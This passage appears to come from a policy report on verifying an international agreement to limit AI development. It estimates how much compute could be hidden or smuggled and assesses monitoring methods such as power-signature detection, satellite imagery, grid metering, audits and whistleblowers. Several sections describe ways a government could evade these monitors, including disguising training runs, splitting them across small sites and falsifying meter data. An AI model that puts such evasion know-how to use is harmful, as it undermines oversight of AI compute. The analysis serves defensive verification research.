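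This breakout time depends on how much enrichment one bomb requires, how much of that work has already been done on the existing stockpile, and how fast the centrifuges can do the rest. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and a breakout time of two to three months. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of the oldest type for ten years, and to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent for fifteen. The cut in centrifuges makes enrichment about 3.75 times slower, which alone would lengthen the breakout time to roughly eight to eleven months. Removing most of the partly enriched stockpile accounts for the rest of the increase to a year.

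The choice of a year had more to do with bombers than with centrifuges. Gary Samore, who had recently left the White House, suggested the figure in January 2014, saying it would leave more than enough time to destroy the facility. By October Secretary of State John Kerry was calling a one-year minimum the standard for the talks, without mentioning force. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, objected that new sanctions would not take hold within a year, so the figure made sense only with a military threat behind it. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, a commentary from the same period, added that American officials would first have to validate any evidence of cheating, which would use up part of the year. The requirement is therefore

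time to detect + time to confirm + time to respond < breakout time

and the same breakout time can be long enough for an air strike and too short for sanctions.

The breakout figure was cautious in one respect. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* notes that it covered only the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium gas for one bomb. Building the weapon would take several more months, and a government was unlikely to risk everything on a single untested device.

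The calculation covered only the plants Iran had declared. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Acton (2015) calls this route "sneak-out" in *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal*. Iran had failed to properly declare three of the four facilities where it had enriched uranium. According to the Crisis Group, almost every country that had sought nuclear weapons in the previous three decades had tried the secret route. Removing centrifuges from a declared plant does not slow an undeclared one, so the US government listed the covert route separately from the two enrichment plants and the reactor at Arak in a statement reproduced by The Iran Primer.

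The negotiators dealt with it by monitoring the supply chain. Inspectors would watch Iran's uranium mills for 25 years and its production of centrifuge rotors for 20, and a special channel would approve nuclear imports. To supply a hidden plant, Iran would have to divert material under surveillance or obtain it secretly elsewhere, and either could expose the project. Inspectors could also demand access to suspicious sites, although Iran could delay them for up to 24 days. Acton thought the delay hardly mattered, because traces of nuclear material stay on surfaces for years. The IAEA had found some at one Iranian site even after Iran tried to clean it. Acton admitted that inspectors might still miss a small centrifuge plant, but argued that they would be much more likely to miss it without a deal.

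In January 2019, after the United States had left the agreement but while Iran was still keeping to its limits, American intelligence put Iran's breakout time at about a year. After Iran stopped keeping to the limits, that year of warning shrank to three or four months by December 2020, according to the Arms Control Association (2021).

### Hidden weapons among fewer permitted ones

Brown's double bind worked because the arsenals were large. In 1961 the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued the converse, that hidden weapons matter more as permitted arsenals shrink. Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,000 warheads and one side hides ten more. Those ten give it an advantage of 1 per cent. If the treaty allows 20, the same ten give it an advantage of 50 per cent. If the treaty allows none, the side that cheats is the only one with warheads.

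Ratios can mislead, however, because deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack. *The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) judges limits on missiles in this way. Suppose each missile carries one warhead, which has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. If each side has 1,000 missiles, an all-out attack leaves the victim with 500 on average, or 497.5 if the attacker has hidden ten more. If each side has 20, the victim keeps ten, or 7.5 if the attacker has hidden ten more. The hidden missiles destroy 2.5 more weapons in both cases, which is trivial when 500 would otherwise survive but serious when only ten would, although even seven warheads could destroy seven cities.

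Ford applies the argument to Nitze's standard. He wrote in 2009 that if China had 200 to 300 warheads, material for another 30 would not entirely upset the balance, but that material for even one or two is significant for a country with no nuclear weapons. In a world without nuclear weapons, he thinks a violation becomes militarily significant "essentially immediately", which makes effective verification of complete disarmament extremely hard.

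Supporters of disarmament can reply that the other states could rearm. If those states kept their scientists and some of their factories, and could build new warheads in three months, the cheat would have a monopoly for only that long before facing several angry nuclear powers. This might well deter a government that wanted a lasting advantage. But three months is long enough to issue an ultimatum or bomb the factories. When all states are ready to rearm, each also has a reason to start rearming first in a crisis, and the factories they keep make illegal work easier to hide. A Carnegie Endowment paper on verifying disarmament treats this readiness as temporary, ending either in true zero or in a return to nuclear arms, probably with different countries holding them.

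SIPRI also replies, in its concluding chapter, that countries disarm only as they become less suspicious of each other, so the demand for verification need not grow as arsenals shrink and might even fall. This is plausible when disarmament takes decades, but much less reassuring when rivals suddenly accept a strict limit because they fear a technology.

It is also unclear who would enforce a ban on a powerful state. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) concluded that a world without nuclear weapons would need the ability to authorise force against a violator, but acknowledged that weaker states would hesitate to act against a great power. Samore could plan on destroying an Iranian facility, but neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war.

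### Setting the numbers for AI

The parties to an AI agreement would first have to decide which capability counts as significant, such as automating AI research, designing a dangerous pathogen or breaking into military networks. Each would require a different amount of compute. The parties could then define a significant quantity of compute, as the IAEA does for plutonium (eight kilograms). Unlike the plutonium figure, the compute figure would have to fall as algorithms improve.

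The warning time would also shrink. Suppose the parties consider a model significant if training it with today's methods takes 10²⁶ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of its top speed, would need about 290 days to train one. If better methods cut the compute required to a third of the previous year's level every year, a run started a year later would take about 96 days, and one started after two years about 32. If confirming the evidence and responding takes 60 days, inspectors would have about 230 days to find the first run and 36 to find the second. The third would finish before the response was complete, even if inspectors found it on its first day.

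Delays in access would also weaken inspections more than they did in Iran, because a data centre leaves no radioactive dust. In 24 days its operators could erase their records and copy the model elsewhere, though hiding thousands of chips would be harder. Baker's worry about marginal violations applies too, since a government could move chips out of declared sites a few at a time or split a training run among several small clusters.

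The amount of warning needed depends on how the other parties would respond. Cutting off chip supplies might take months to have any effect, and it would not stop a cluster that already had its chips. The other parties could also resume their own development, the AI equivalent of rearming, but that would help only if they could catch up before the violator gained a decisive advantage. Whether they could is the main uncertainty in applying the argument about small arsenals to a halt on AI.

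Governments would probably argue over these numbers much as they argued over test bans. Daley expects a cycle in which a government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, the restrictions leave more doubt about cheating, and politicians on the other side use that doubt to demand more access. He proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what would follow, and that they jointly test monitoring methods before their negotiating positions harden. An opponent could still object that some evasion is conceivable, but would have to weigh that possibility against measured results and the risks of having no agreement.

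## How much computing power could be hidden when an agreement begins?

Even if the parties agreed on what counts as a significant quantity of compute, each would wonder whether the other had hidden that much before signing. Published estimates of how much compute could escape an agreement range from 10,000 to nearly three million H100e. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about when the agreement starts and how many AI chips exist by then.

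### A guess, a forecast and a subtraction

The lowest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress toward superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100e outside monitored sites, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. Aaron Scher later guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under such a treaty, though he said nobody knows. His guess includes chips hidden before the treaty starts and ordinary graphics chips adapted for AI.

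The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a more specific estimate in *Plan A*, its July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly. The group assumed that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both the diversion and the American monitoring are competent. China could then keep between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The reported median is about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for later detection. Because "unambiguous" is a demanding standard, American officials might strongly suspect that a stock of this size exists without being able to prove it.

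The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029. The group's median estimate of how much could be hidden is about 1.5 million H100e, or 0.75 per cent of that total, with an interval from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The covert Chinese project in the story has only about 500,000 H100e, a third of the median, so readers who mistake that figure for the group's central estimate will underestimate how much computing power could be hidden.

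The percentages can also mislead, because the hidden chips would all come from one country's share. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. But China had only roughly 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, going by Epoch AI's figures below. If it has the same share in 2029, 1.5 million H100e would be about one in twelve of its chips, and 2.8 million nearly one in six.

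Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start instead from the number of chips produced. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

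A million is about 5 per cent of the chips, far more than the forecasters' 1.4 per cent, because it includes chips whose owners would honestly declare them but haven't been asked. Inspectors with access to suppliers' sales records would reduce the figure. But more than a million chips could be hidden, since a government could tell a company with clear purchase records to leave some of its chips out of the declaration. Knowing who bought a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres had located only 15 per cent of the total.

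### What smuggling shows

Nobody has yet hidden chips from an AI treaty, but smugglers have been getting them past American export controls for years. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and later tightened the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had reached China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

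Every smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so Epoch estimated the total at both points. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power. In one, prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites.

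Epoch then reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. Next, it scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central estimate is that investigators have found a quarter of the trade, a rate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch thinks could be from 10 to 80 per cent.

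For the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for users who arrange their own imports. Drawing on reporters' visits and interviews, it assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The published estimate averages the two, with more weight on the diversion cases. Epoch acknowledges that averaging raised the median and narrowed the interval, so some of the apparent precision comes from the method. Earlier estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to reach 452,000 H100e through 2025, and Epoch borrowed CNAS's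 method for the resale market. Separate but informal evidence comes from a Chinese start-up founder, who said that China had more than 100,000 H100s in 2024 (reported by CNAS, 2025).

Trade records reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. One smuggler reportedly sold 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments together would have held fewer than 300 chips.

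Chips smuggled into China may be used openly there. Reselling them is legal, so dealers advertise, and many of the chips probably run in commercial data centres that the Chinese government could declare without embarrassment. The smugglers also had an easier job than a government cheating on a treaty would. They had to get past American export officials, but China had no obligation to help find the chips. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have to account for them and admit foreign inspectors. However, a government can order its companies to keep quiet, and it can leave chips already in the country undeclared, without having to get any across a border.

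Hidden compute could therefore be more or less than the smuggling total. The total does show that sellers can lose track of several hundred thousand H100e in two years, even while their own government is trying to prevent it. If China declared three-quarters of the 660,000 and hid the rest, the hidden 165,000 would be 0.75 per cent of the world stock, the same share as the AI Futures Project's median forecast. No evidence supports that particular split, but it makes the forecast look reasonable.

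### Why the figures differ

| Estimate | Date | Size | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Scher | After November 2025 | 10,000–500,000 H100e | Chips that escape monitoring under MIRI's treaty |
| *Plan A*, forecast | July 2026 | 0.1–1.4% of world compute, median about 1.5 million H100e | Chips China could divert with a year's preparation, before later detection |
| *Plan A*, story | July 2026 | About 500,000 H100e | Chips held by the covert project in the scenario |
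| Koopmanschap and Barten | July 2026 | Around a million chips | Chips worldwide with no traceable owner |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | 290,000–1.6 million H100e, median 660,000 | Chips smuggled into China through 2025, whether or not it would declare them |

Growth in the world stock explains much of the difference between the first two rows. With a world stock of 20 million H100e, roughly the total at the end of 2025, the forecasters' 0.1 to 1.4 per cent would be 20,000 to 280,000, which is entirely within Scher's range. It would be 60,000 to 840,000 with 60 million, and 200,000 to 2.8 million with the scenario's 200 million. MIRI designed its treaty to work if governments adopted it immediately, while the AI Futures Project had a 2029 deal in mind. Waiting could therefore make the hidden stock ten times larger even if inspectors found the same share of chips.

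A government that expects a treaty can also start putting chips aside early. The last year before signing matters most because that is when the most chips are available. By Epoch's figures, smuggling rose from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because newer chips are more powerful. The AI Futures Project assumes one year of preparation, but governments may have longer. The nuclear test ban talks lasted five years, and Chinese and American officials have now been discussing AI limits in public for months.

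Domestic production is harder to account for. American sales records don't cover the AI chips that Huawei designs and SMIC manufactures in China, so before a deal the United States would have to estimate China's output from outside. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found so much variation in its estimate of the country's total that it urged the US government to collect information from cloud companies. Epoch's interval for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million H100e. At the end of 2025, a Chinese declaration could have omitted several hundred thousand H100e and still looked plausible to an American analyst. The AI Futures Project's percentages are for China only, but Chinese officials would have the same worry about the much larger American stock.

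Better records could reduce the uncertainty fairly quickly. Growing from 20 million to 200 million H100e in three years means the stock slightly more than doubles every year. At that rate, chips made before today would be only about 22 per cent of the stock in two years. Governments that began registering every new chip two years before an agreement would have records for nearly four-fifths of the chips when it started. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips from the factory onward because inspectors may not be able to find every data centre. The United States has taken a first step with its January 2026 rules for selling certain chips to China, which require chipmakers to verify who their customers and their customers' customers are, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance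 State*.

Phones and home computers would be hard to use for secret training, even though there are so many of them. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world, which no government could do secretly. The group thinks consumer chips would need limits or a redesign if production approached twice its current level, which on present trends would happen in the mid-2030s.

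### What happens to the hidden chips

Chips wear out, so a hidden stock would shrink over time. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes that a data centre operates for three years because its chips often last only that long. If a third of the stock failed every year, 500,000 H100e would fall to about 66,000 after five years. That rate is probably too high, because companies often retire working chips when new ones are cheaper to run, whereas a covert project that couldn't buy replacements would keep using the old ones. If only 10 per cent failed each year, 295,000 H100e would be left after five years and 174,000 after ten. Scher also expects the stock to shrink but knows of no good estimate of how long the chips last.

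The decline depends on keeping new chips away from the covert project. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. No country today could build a secret factory for frontier chips. If inspectors tracked all new chips into monitored sites, they would only need to search for chips made before the agreement began. As a last resort, the parties could stop producing new chips.

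Diverting even a small share of a large industry's chips would still matter. Suppose factories made 100 million H100e in a year and one chip in a thousand went to a covert project. A project that already had 500,000 H100e would gain 100,000 and lose 50,000 at a 10 per cent failure rate, so it would grow. Inspectors would have to be especially thorough at Chinese factories, whose past output is the least certain, and at American ones if Chinese officials are to believe the count.

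Even a hidden stock that never wore out would fall behind if permitted sites kept adding chips. A hidden stock of 500,000 H100e would be 0.25% the size of a permitted stock of 200 million, and about 0.06% if the permitted stock doubled twice. The old chips would also become expensive to run relative to new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chip performance per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year, so after five years new chips would do roughly ten times as much computing with the same electricity. A treaty that froze chip production would stop both trends. The covert project's share of the world's compute would then fall only if its chips failed faster than everyone else's or inspectors found them.

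## How likely is a hidden project to be found later?

A government that hides chips before an agreement begins must keep them hidden year after year while the other parties keep looking. It could also do forbidden work at a data centre that inspectors already visit. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a careful cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of exposure (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Monitoring is therefore only about as good as its weakest part.

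The main kinds of monitoring differ in what they observe and in how soon governments could use them:

| Method | What it observes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain accounting | How many chips suppliers made and who bought them | Could begin now; weakest for chips already sold |
| Satellite images and power data | Buildings with heavy cooling; large, steady electricity use | In use now; satellites miss small sites |
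| Inspection of declared sites | How many chips a site holds and whether they stay there | Could begin now |
| Devices in or beside the chips | What the chips are computing | Needs years of research |
| Auditors inside companies | Code, messages and records of experiments | Could begin now if both governments allow it |
| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts are consistent | Could begin now; depends on how well people lie |
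| Whistleblower programmes | What insiders choose to report | Could begin now; depends on how loyal insiders are |
| National intelligence | Communications, purchases, hiring, informants' reports | In use now; hard for other countries to check |

### Finding an undeclared site

Supplier records are most useful for chips made after an agreement starts. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check random samples of chips throughout their lives, from the factory to destruction. Sampling catches large diversions quickly. If 1 per cent of the chips on record are missing and inspectors ask to see 300 at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. But a sample drawn from the records cannot reveal chips that were never recorded.

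Satellites can find large sites without the host country's permission. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre with 10,000 H100e uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In the test they cite, software that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The test did not account for concealment. If a government tried to hide its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better than this one published test suggests.

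Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's proposed treaty would leave unregistered, draw about 26 kilowatts (kW) with their cooling. That is as much as 20 American households use, and the chips draw it day and night, whereas most businesses use far less when closed. Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. Illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia once stole about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at an estimated 20 to 40 kW per site. The local utility compared the power on its supply lines with what its customers' meters recorded, traced the gaps, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

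But Parshall's method assumes that inspectors can trust the utility's data, and a government running a secret project could falsify that data or generate its own power. Grid monitoring would therefore be better at catching a company hiding from its own government than a government hiding from a rival. Foreign inspectors would need to read the meters themselves.

A large project would be hard to hide at a single site. The 500,000 H100-equivalents in the *Plan A* story would draw about 650 MW if they were actual H100s, based on a figure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. That is roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips would need less power, but the site would still be much larger than the smallest that satellites can find. Spreading training over many small sites weakens rules based on cluster size, and researchers have proposed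 several countermeasures.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit to the institute's draft treaty. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, even if its computing power were below the existing limit. MIRI estimates that a secret project would then need five times as many sites and cost nearly twice as much. It also wants governments to start tracking as many existing chips as possible on the first day, reward whistleblowers and allow inspections at short notice.

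Splitting a project across more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If inspectors visit a random fraction f of many possible locations, the chance that they miss all m hidden sites is (1 − f)^m. Parshall considers a run of 10²⁶ FLOP split among about 130 of the smallest sites, in a country with 235,000 buildings that could conceal one. About 2,650 visits a year would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years. A run a tenth of that size would need only 13 sites, and the same chance of finding one would require about 24,000 visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the American workplace safety agency makes. These figures assume that inspectors always detect the chips when they visit a site.

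### Monitoring chips that inspectors know about

Inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras at declared sites, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Determining what the chips compute is harder. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do it, all of which need more research: security features inside the chip that record its work, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use.

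Power meters have had some success at revealing undisclosed AI training in simulations. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute, pause to exchange results and compute again about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls rhythmically. Answering users' questions produces no steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that looks for the training rhythm in readings from a meter outside the operator's control. The software recognised at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. When the simulated operator tried to disguise a run, the software still detected at least 87 per cent within a day, and the most effective disguise would have roughly doubled or tripled the compute needed. The researchers have not yet tested the software at a real data centre,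 where other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

Recognising a training run is easier than measuring how much work a site has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly. Letting inspectors rerun the declared work, along with other restrictions, reduced the uncertainty to about 6 per cent of a machine's capacity. If China had 18 million H100e at declared sites in 2029, which is its present share of the world total in *Plan A*, 6 per cent would be about 1.1 million, not far below the 1.5 million that the forecasters think it could hide elsewhere.

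To exploit this margin, a government would need helpers at many sites, and auditors inside the companies would have a good chance of noticing. Choussat and Khoja propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese auditors could read everything but change nothing. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments, so they would mainly need to give the auditors access. The auditors could use AI agents to search the logs, then question staff about anything odd.

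Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a precedent from nuclear power, where the American regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978. He also suggests that auditors at declared sites could pick up traces of a secret project elsewhere by checking whether training runs use previously undisclosed methods, since those methods may have come from forbidden research. This check would also make it harder for a covert project to use the large declared clusters, but it would not affect a project that used only its own chips.

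### Relying on people to talk

Scher reviews 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find them, and governments could use both now. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could copy this and offer asylum to informants and their families. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that a government could not easily cut off contact.

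Interviews may expose a hidden project even when nobody interviewed means to reveal it, because a large group has trouble keeping a false story consistent. The treaty banning chemical weapons already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Lie detectors would add little at present. Scher notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable, although American intelligence agencies require their use. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better ones because governments could abuse them.

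All these methods work better when more people know the secret. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many who built and maintained the data centres. If each person who knows about a covert project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 39 per cent with 500 people and 5 per cent with 50. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and a government would choose its most loyal staff, but the chance of exposure would still rise with the number of people who know. As AI takes over more of the research, a covert project will need fewer researchers, although it will still need people to run the buildings and give the orders.

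### How the chances add up

A project's yearly chances of staying hidden multiply, as they do for repeated secret nuclear tests. If the chance of discovery is d every year, the project stays hidden for t years with probability (1 − d)^t. At 20 per cent a year, inspectors find half of such projects within about three years, and only 11 per cent stay hidden for ten. At 5 per cent a year, 60 per cent stay hidden for ten years, and half for more than 13.

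Nobody has measured d for a hidden AI project, but chip smuggling gives a very rough idea. Epoch AI estimates that investigators found a quarter of it over two years, which works out at about 13 per cent a year, with a range from 5 to 55 per cent. A government project would be better hidden, but treaty inspectors would have more access, so the true figure could be above or below this range.

Uncertainty about d, the yearly chance of discovery, makes a project more likely to stay hidden for a long time than the average value of d suggests. Suppose half of all covert projects face a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year and half face 5 per cent. After ten years, 35 per cent are still hidden, compared with 26 per cent if every project faced the average chance of 12.5 per cent. About 85 per cent of the projects still hidden are from the 5 per cent group, so inspectors who have searched for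 a decade should expect further discoveries to come slowly.

Combining several methods raises d, but how much depends on whether they fail together. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of monitoring: the three technical ones, plus whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a project in a year and they were fully independent, together they would have a 74 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁶). Fewer than 2 per cent of projects would stay hidden for three years.

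Now suppose that half of all projects have a feature that defeats every layer, while each layer has a 40 per cent chance of exposing each of the other projects. Each layer still catches 20 per cent of projects on average, but together they catch only 48 per cent in the first year, and half of all projects are never found.

Different detection methods could plausibly miss the same project. Taps, sensors and chip features do little to detect old chips that were never recorded. Whistleblowers, interviews and much intelligence work depend on someone disloyal or careless knowing about the project. A small, carefully chosen staff using chips hidden before the agreement could evade all six methods. Inspectors should therefore put extra effort into methods with different weaknesses, such as unannounced searches of buildings, even if each search is unlikely to succeed.

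### What an alarm means

Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. Its monitoring system catches 80 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of cases where the rival is honest. In 1,000 such situations, the 100 cheating rivals set off 80 alarms and the 900 honest ones set off 45, so 80 of the 125 alarms, or 64 per cent, are genuine. Of the 875 cases without an alarm, 20 involve cheating, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of cheating from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

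A 64 per cent chance justifies an urgent inspection, but it is a weak basis for ending a treaty. The result depends heavily on the starting suspicion. If the government had initially put the probability at 1 per cent, the same alarm would have raised it to only 14 per cent. A second alarm from an equally accurate system would raise the probability from 64 to 97 per cent, but only if the two systems' errors are independent. An aluminium smelter with an unusual power pattern, for example, could cause false alarms in two systems that both monitor power use.

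Finding no hidden project is much less reassuring when monitoring is weak. Suppose the estimated probability that one exists is initially 10 per cent. If inspectors would have a 5 per cent chance of finding it each year, ten years without a discovery lower that probability to 6 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance each year, it falls to about 1 per cent over the same period.

Even accurate meters would give inspectors many false alarms to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. The day-long test by Kimpson and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, meters running one such test a day at each of 500 sites would produce about 180 false alarms a year.

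Governments need a routine for investigating alarms before they consider punishment. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation, then conducting a focused investigation, then demanding closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the chips involved. A right to search on short notice would help, but governments may hesitate to use it. The chemical weapons treaty lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded one.

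### What inspectors learn along the way

Part of this reluctance comes from what inspections reveal. According to Daley, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. A state must show enough to prove that it is complying, but a rival could use the same information to attack it in a later war. The conflict is worst when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. Missile silos are easy to see and identify from outside, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors have to go inside to find out which.

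AI data centres are large enough to see, but the same chips may serve customers, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors checking for a forbidden training run could learn which sites the armed forces depend on and how quickly the country could put more chips to military use. Exempting military data centres would protect these secrets but give a covert project an obvious place to hide.

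Daley argues that better monitoring technology also reveals more secrets. The AI systems that search compliance data for violations can draw other conclusions from it too. A series of harmless-looking reports may show how often a company runs experiments, and a record of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. Rivals can also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. A government that expects this will offer less data, which worsens the cycle of doubt and demands for access that Daley fears. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

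Choussat and Khoja would accept the loss of secrets because they expect rivals to steal them anyway. Their argument is reasonable for commercial secrets but much less convincing for military work, which governments protect far better than companies protect their training methods.

The technical reply is to let inspectors check a claim without seeing the evidence behind it. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that both governments have examined and trust. A company would send encrypted records of its work there, and the centre's computers would check them against the treaty. In a similar design by Baker and colleagues, the inspecting side supplies the chips and makes sure the tests aren't rigged, while the inspected side controls what information leaves the building, which might be only a "pass" or "fail".

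Similar protection is available inside some AI chips, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a trial with Anthropic, but it is not yet strong enough to withstand a determined government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Fixing a hardware flaw may mean replacing the chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Daley adds that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, which is far short of protecting a whole treaty against a state's intelligence services.

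Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Choussat and Khoja say inspectors could start now. The two positions are closer than they look, because Harack and colleagues assume states will insist on protecting even their most sensitive work, while Choussat and Khoja assume states will open their companies to each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also finds that physical access can often replace missing technology. The parties could begin with human auditors and replace some of them with confidential checks as the technology improves.

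However, confidential checks work only on data that someone submits, so they cannot show that the list of data centres is complete. To look for unlisted ones, inspectors would still have to enter buildings, read electricity meters and question people whom the host government may have legitimate reasons to keep away from foreigners.

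## How fast could a hidden project advance?

A covert project that inspectors never find has a fixed stock of chips and probably a small staff, while its competitors at the permitted sites have far more of both. With several hundred thousand chips, it could easily train one large model. Making better ones would be slow unless its staff could copy what the permitted companies discover.

### One training run

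A cluster of 10,000 H100e, as in the earlier example, performs about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days. The covert project in *Plan A* has 500,000 H100e, so it could do 50 times as much in the same period, or about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Figures in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) imply that the frontier models of 2025 took roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. In theory, 500,000 hidden chips could reproduce any of them in less than a week, if the engineers knew the methods.

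A project that only repeats known methods won't get beyond known results. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, at a cost of about $5.6 million. It used H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and 500,000 of them would finish the job in under six hours. But as Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to Congress, the $5.6 million paid for only the final run, and not for the hundreds of experiments from which DeepSeek's engineers learned how to do it. To get ahead, a covert project would need to run its own experiments, most of which would fail. It would need chips for those experiments and for the AI agents that help with the research, and it would have none to spare during a 100-day training run that used every chip.

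### From chips to research speed

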